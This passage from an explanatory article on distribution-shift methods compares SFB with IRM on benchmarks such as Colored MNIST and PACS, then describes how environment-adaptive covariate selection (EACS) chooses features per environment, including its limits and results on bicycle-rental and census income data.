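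| Test | Ordinary training | IRM | SFB before adapting | SFB after adapting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, assumptions hold | 9.9% | 74.9% | 74.7% | 89.2% |
| Simulation, $S$ also affects $V$ | 11.6% | 69.6% | 74.9% | 88.6% |
| Colored MNIST | 27.9% | 69.7% | 70.6% | 88.1% |
| PACS, photographs | 93.0% | 93.3% | 93.7% | 95.8% |
| PACS, sketches | 65.4% | 65.6% | 69.7% | 71.8% |

On Colored MNIST, SFB came within two points of a model trained on labelled data from the test environment (89.9%). It also did well in the second simulation, which violates the independence assumption. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the violation may be mild in that test environment, or that a weaker condition is enough. On PACS, adapting added two to three points for every style of picture. On Camelyon17, which contains tissue images from different hospitals, all methods performed about equally well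 after proper tuning.

SFB needs a good stable predictor, so it inherits the problems of IRM or whichever method supplies one. If the predictor actually relies on $V$, its pseudo-labels will reflect the correlation from the training environments, and SFB will learn that correlation again.

### Choosing features for each environment

Zuo and Wang's method, environment-adaptive covariate selection (EACS, January 2026), changes only which features the model uses and leaves the relation between the features and the response as it was in training.

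1. Fit one model to the pooled training data for each candidate set of features.
2. In each training environment, measure the error of every model and summarise the features, for instance by their standard deviations and correlations.
3. Learn a rule, such as a small decision tree, that uses the summary to choose the set with the lowest error.
4. In a new environment, compute the summary from unlabelled records and use the chosen model.

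In the running example, noise in $X$ raises the variance of $X$ without affecting $C_2$, so the rule can learn to drop $X$ when its variance is unusually high. It can learn this only if something disrupted the proxy in some of the training environments. Nobody has to know which features are causes, but the mechanism that produces $Y$ must stay the same.

Choosing features from unlabelled data also requires that the changes calling for different sets look different in that data. Extra noise with a variance of 8 raises the variance of $X$ from 3 to 11 whether it enters through $C_1$ or directly through $X$, and the recorded features have the same joint distribution in both cases. The error with $X$ is 3.5 either way, but the error without it is 10 if the noise enters through $C_1$ and 2 if it enters directly through $X$. No method that uses only the features can choose correctly in both cases,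 so someone has to know which kind of change is plausible.

In simulations without this ambiguity, EACS had an average error of 2.11, compared with 2.29 for always keeping $X$ and 3.38 for always dropping it. But EACS needs enough data to learn the rule. With only five training environments for each type of shift and very noisy responses, its error was 2.80, higher than the 2.49 for always keeping $X$.

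Zuo and Wang also predicted hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from four weather measurements, treating each of 730 days as an environment. EACS had a mean squared error of 33.8, compared with 35.1 for least squares with all four features. ICP found no invariant set, so it predicted a constant and had an error of 47.4. A regression that let every coefficient vary with the day's weather summary was the most accurate, with an error of 30.4.

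That extra freedom can lead to large errors in an unfamiliar environment. One test used census data to predict the logarithm of income in states absent from training. When EACS and the flexible regression learned their own summaries, both had errors of about 0.61, barely below the 0.62 of least squares. With a fixed summary, EACS had an error of 0.62, while the flexible regression's error rose to 1.18. Most of that increase came from Alaska, whose summary was far outside the range of the training states. The flexible regression's error there was 24.1, compared with 0.89 for EACS and 0.78 for least squares with every feature.
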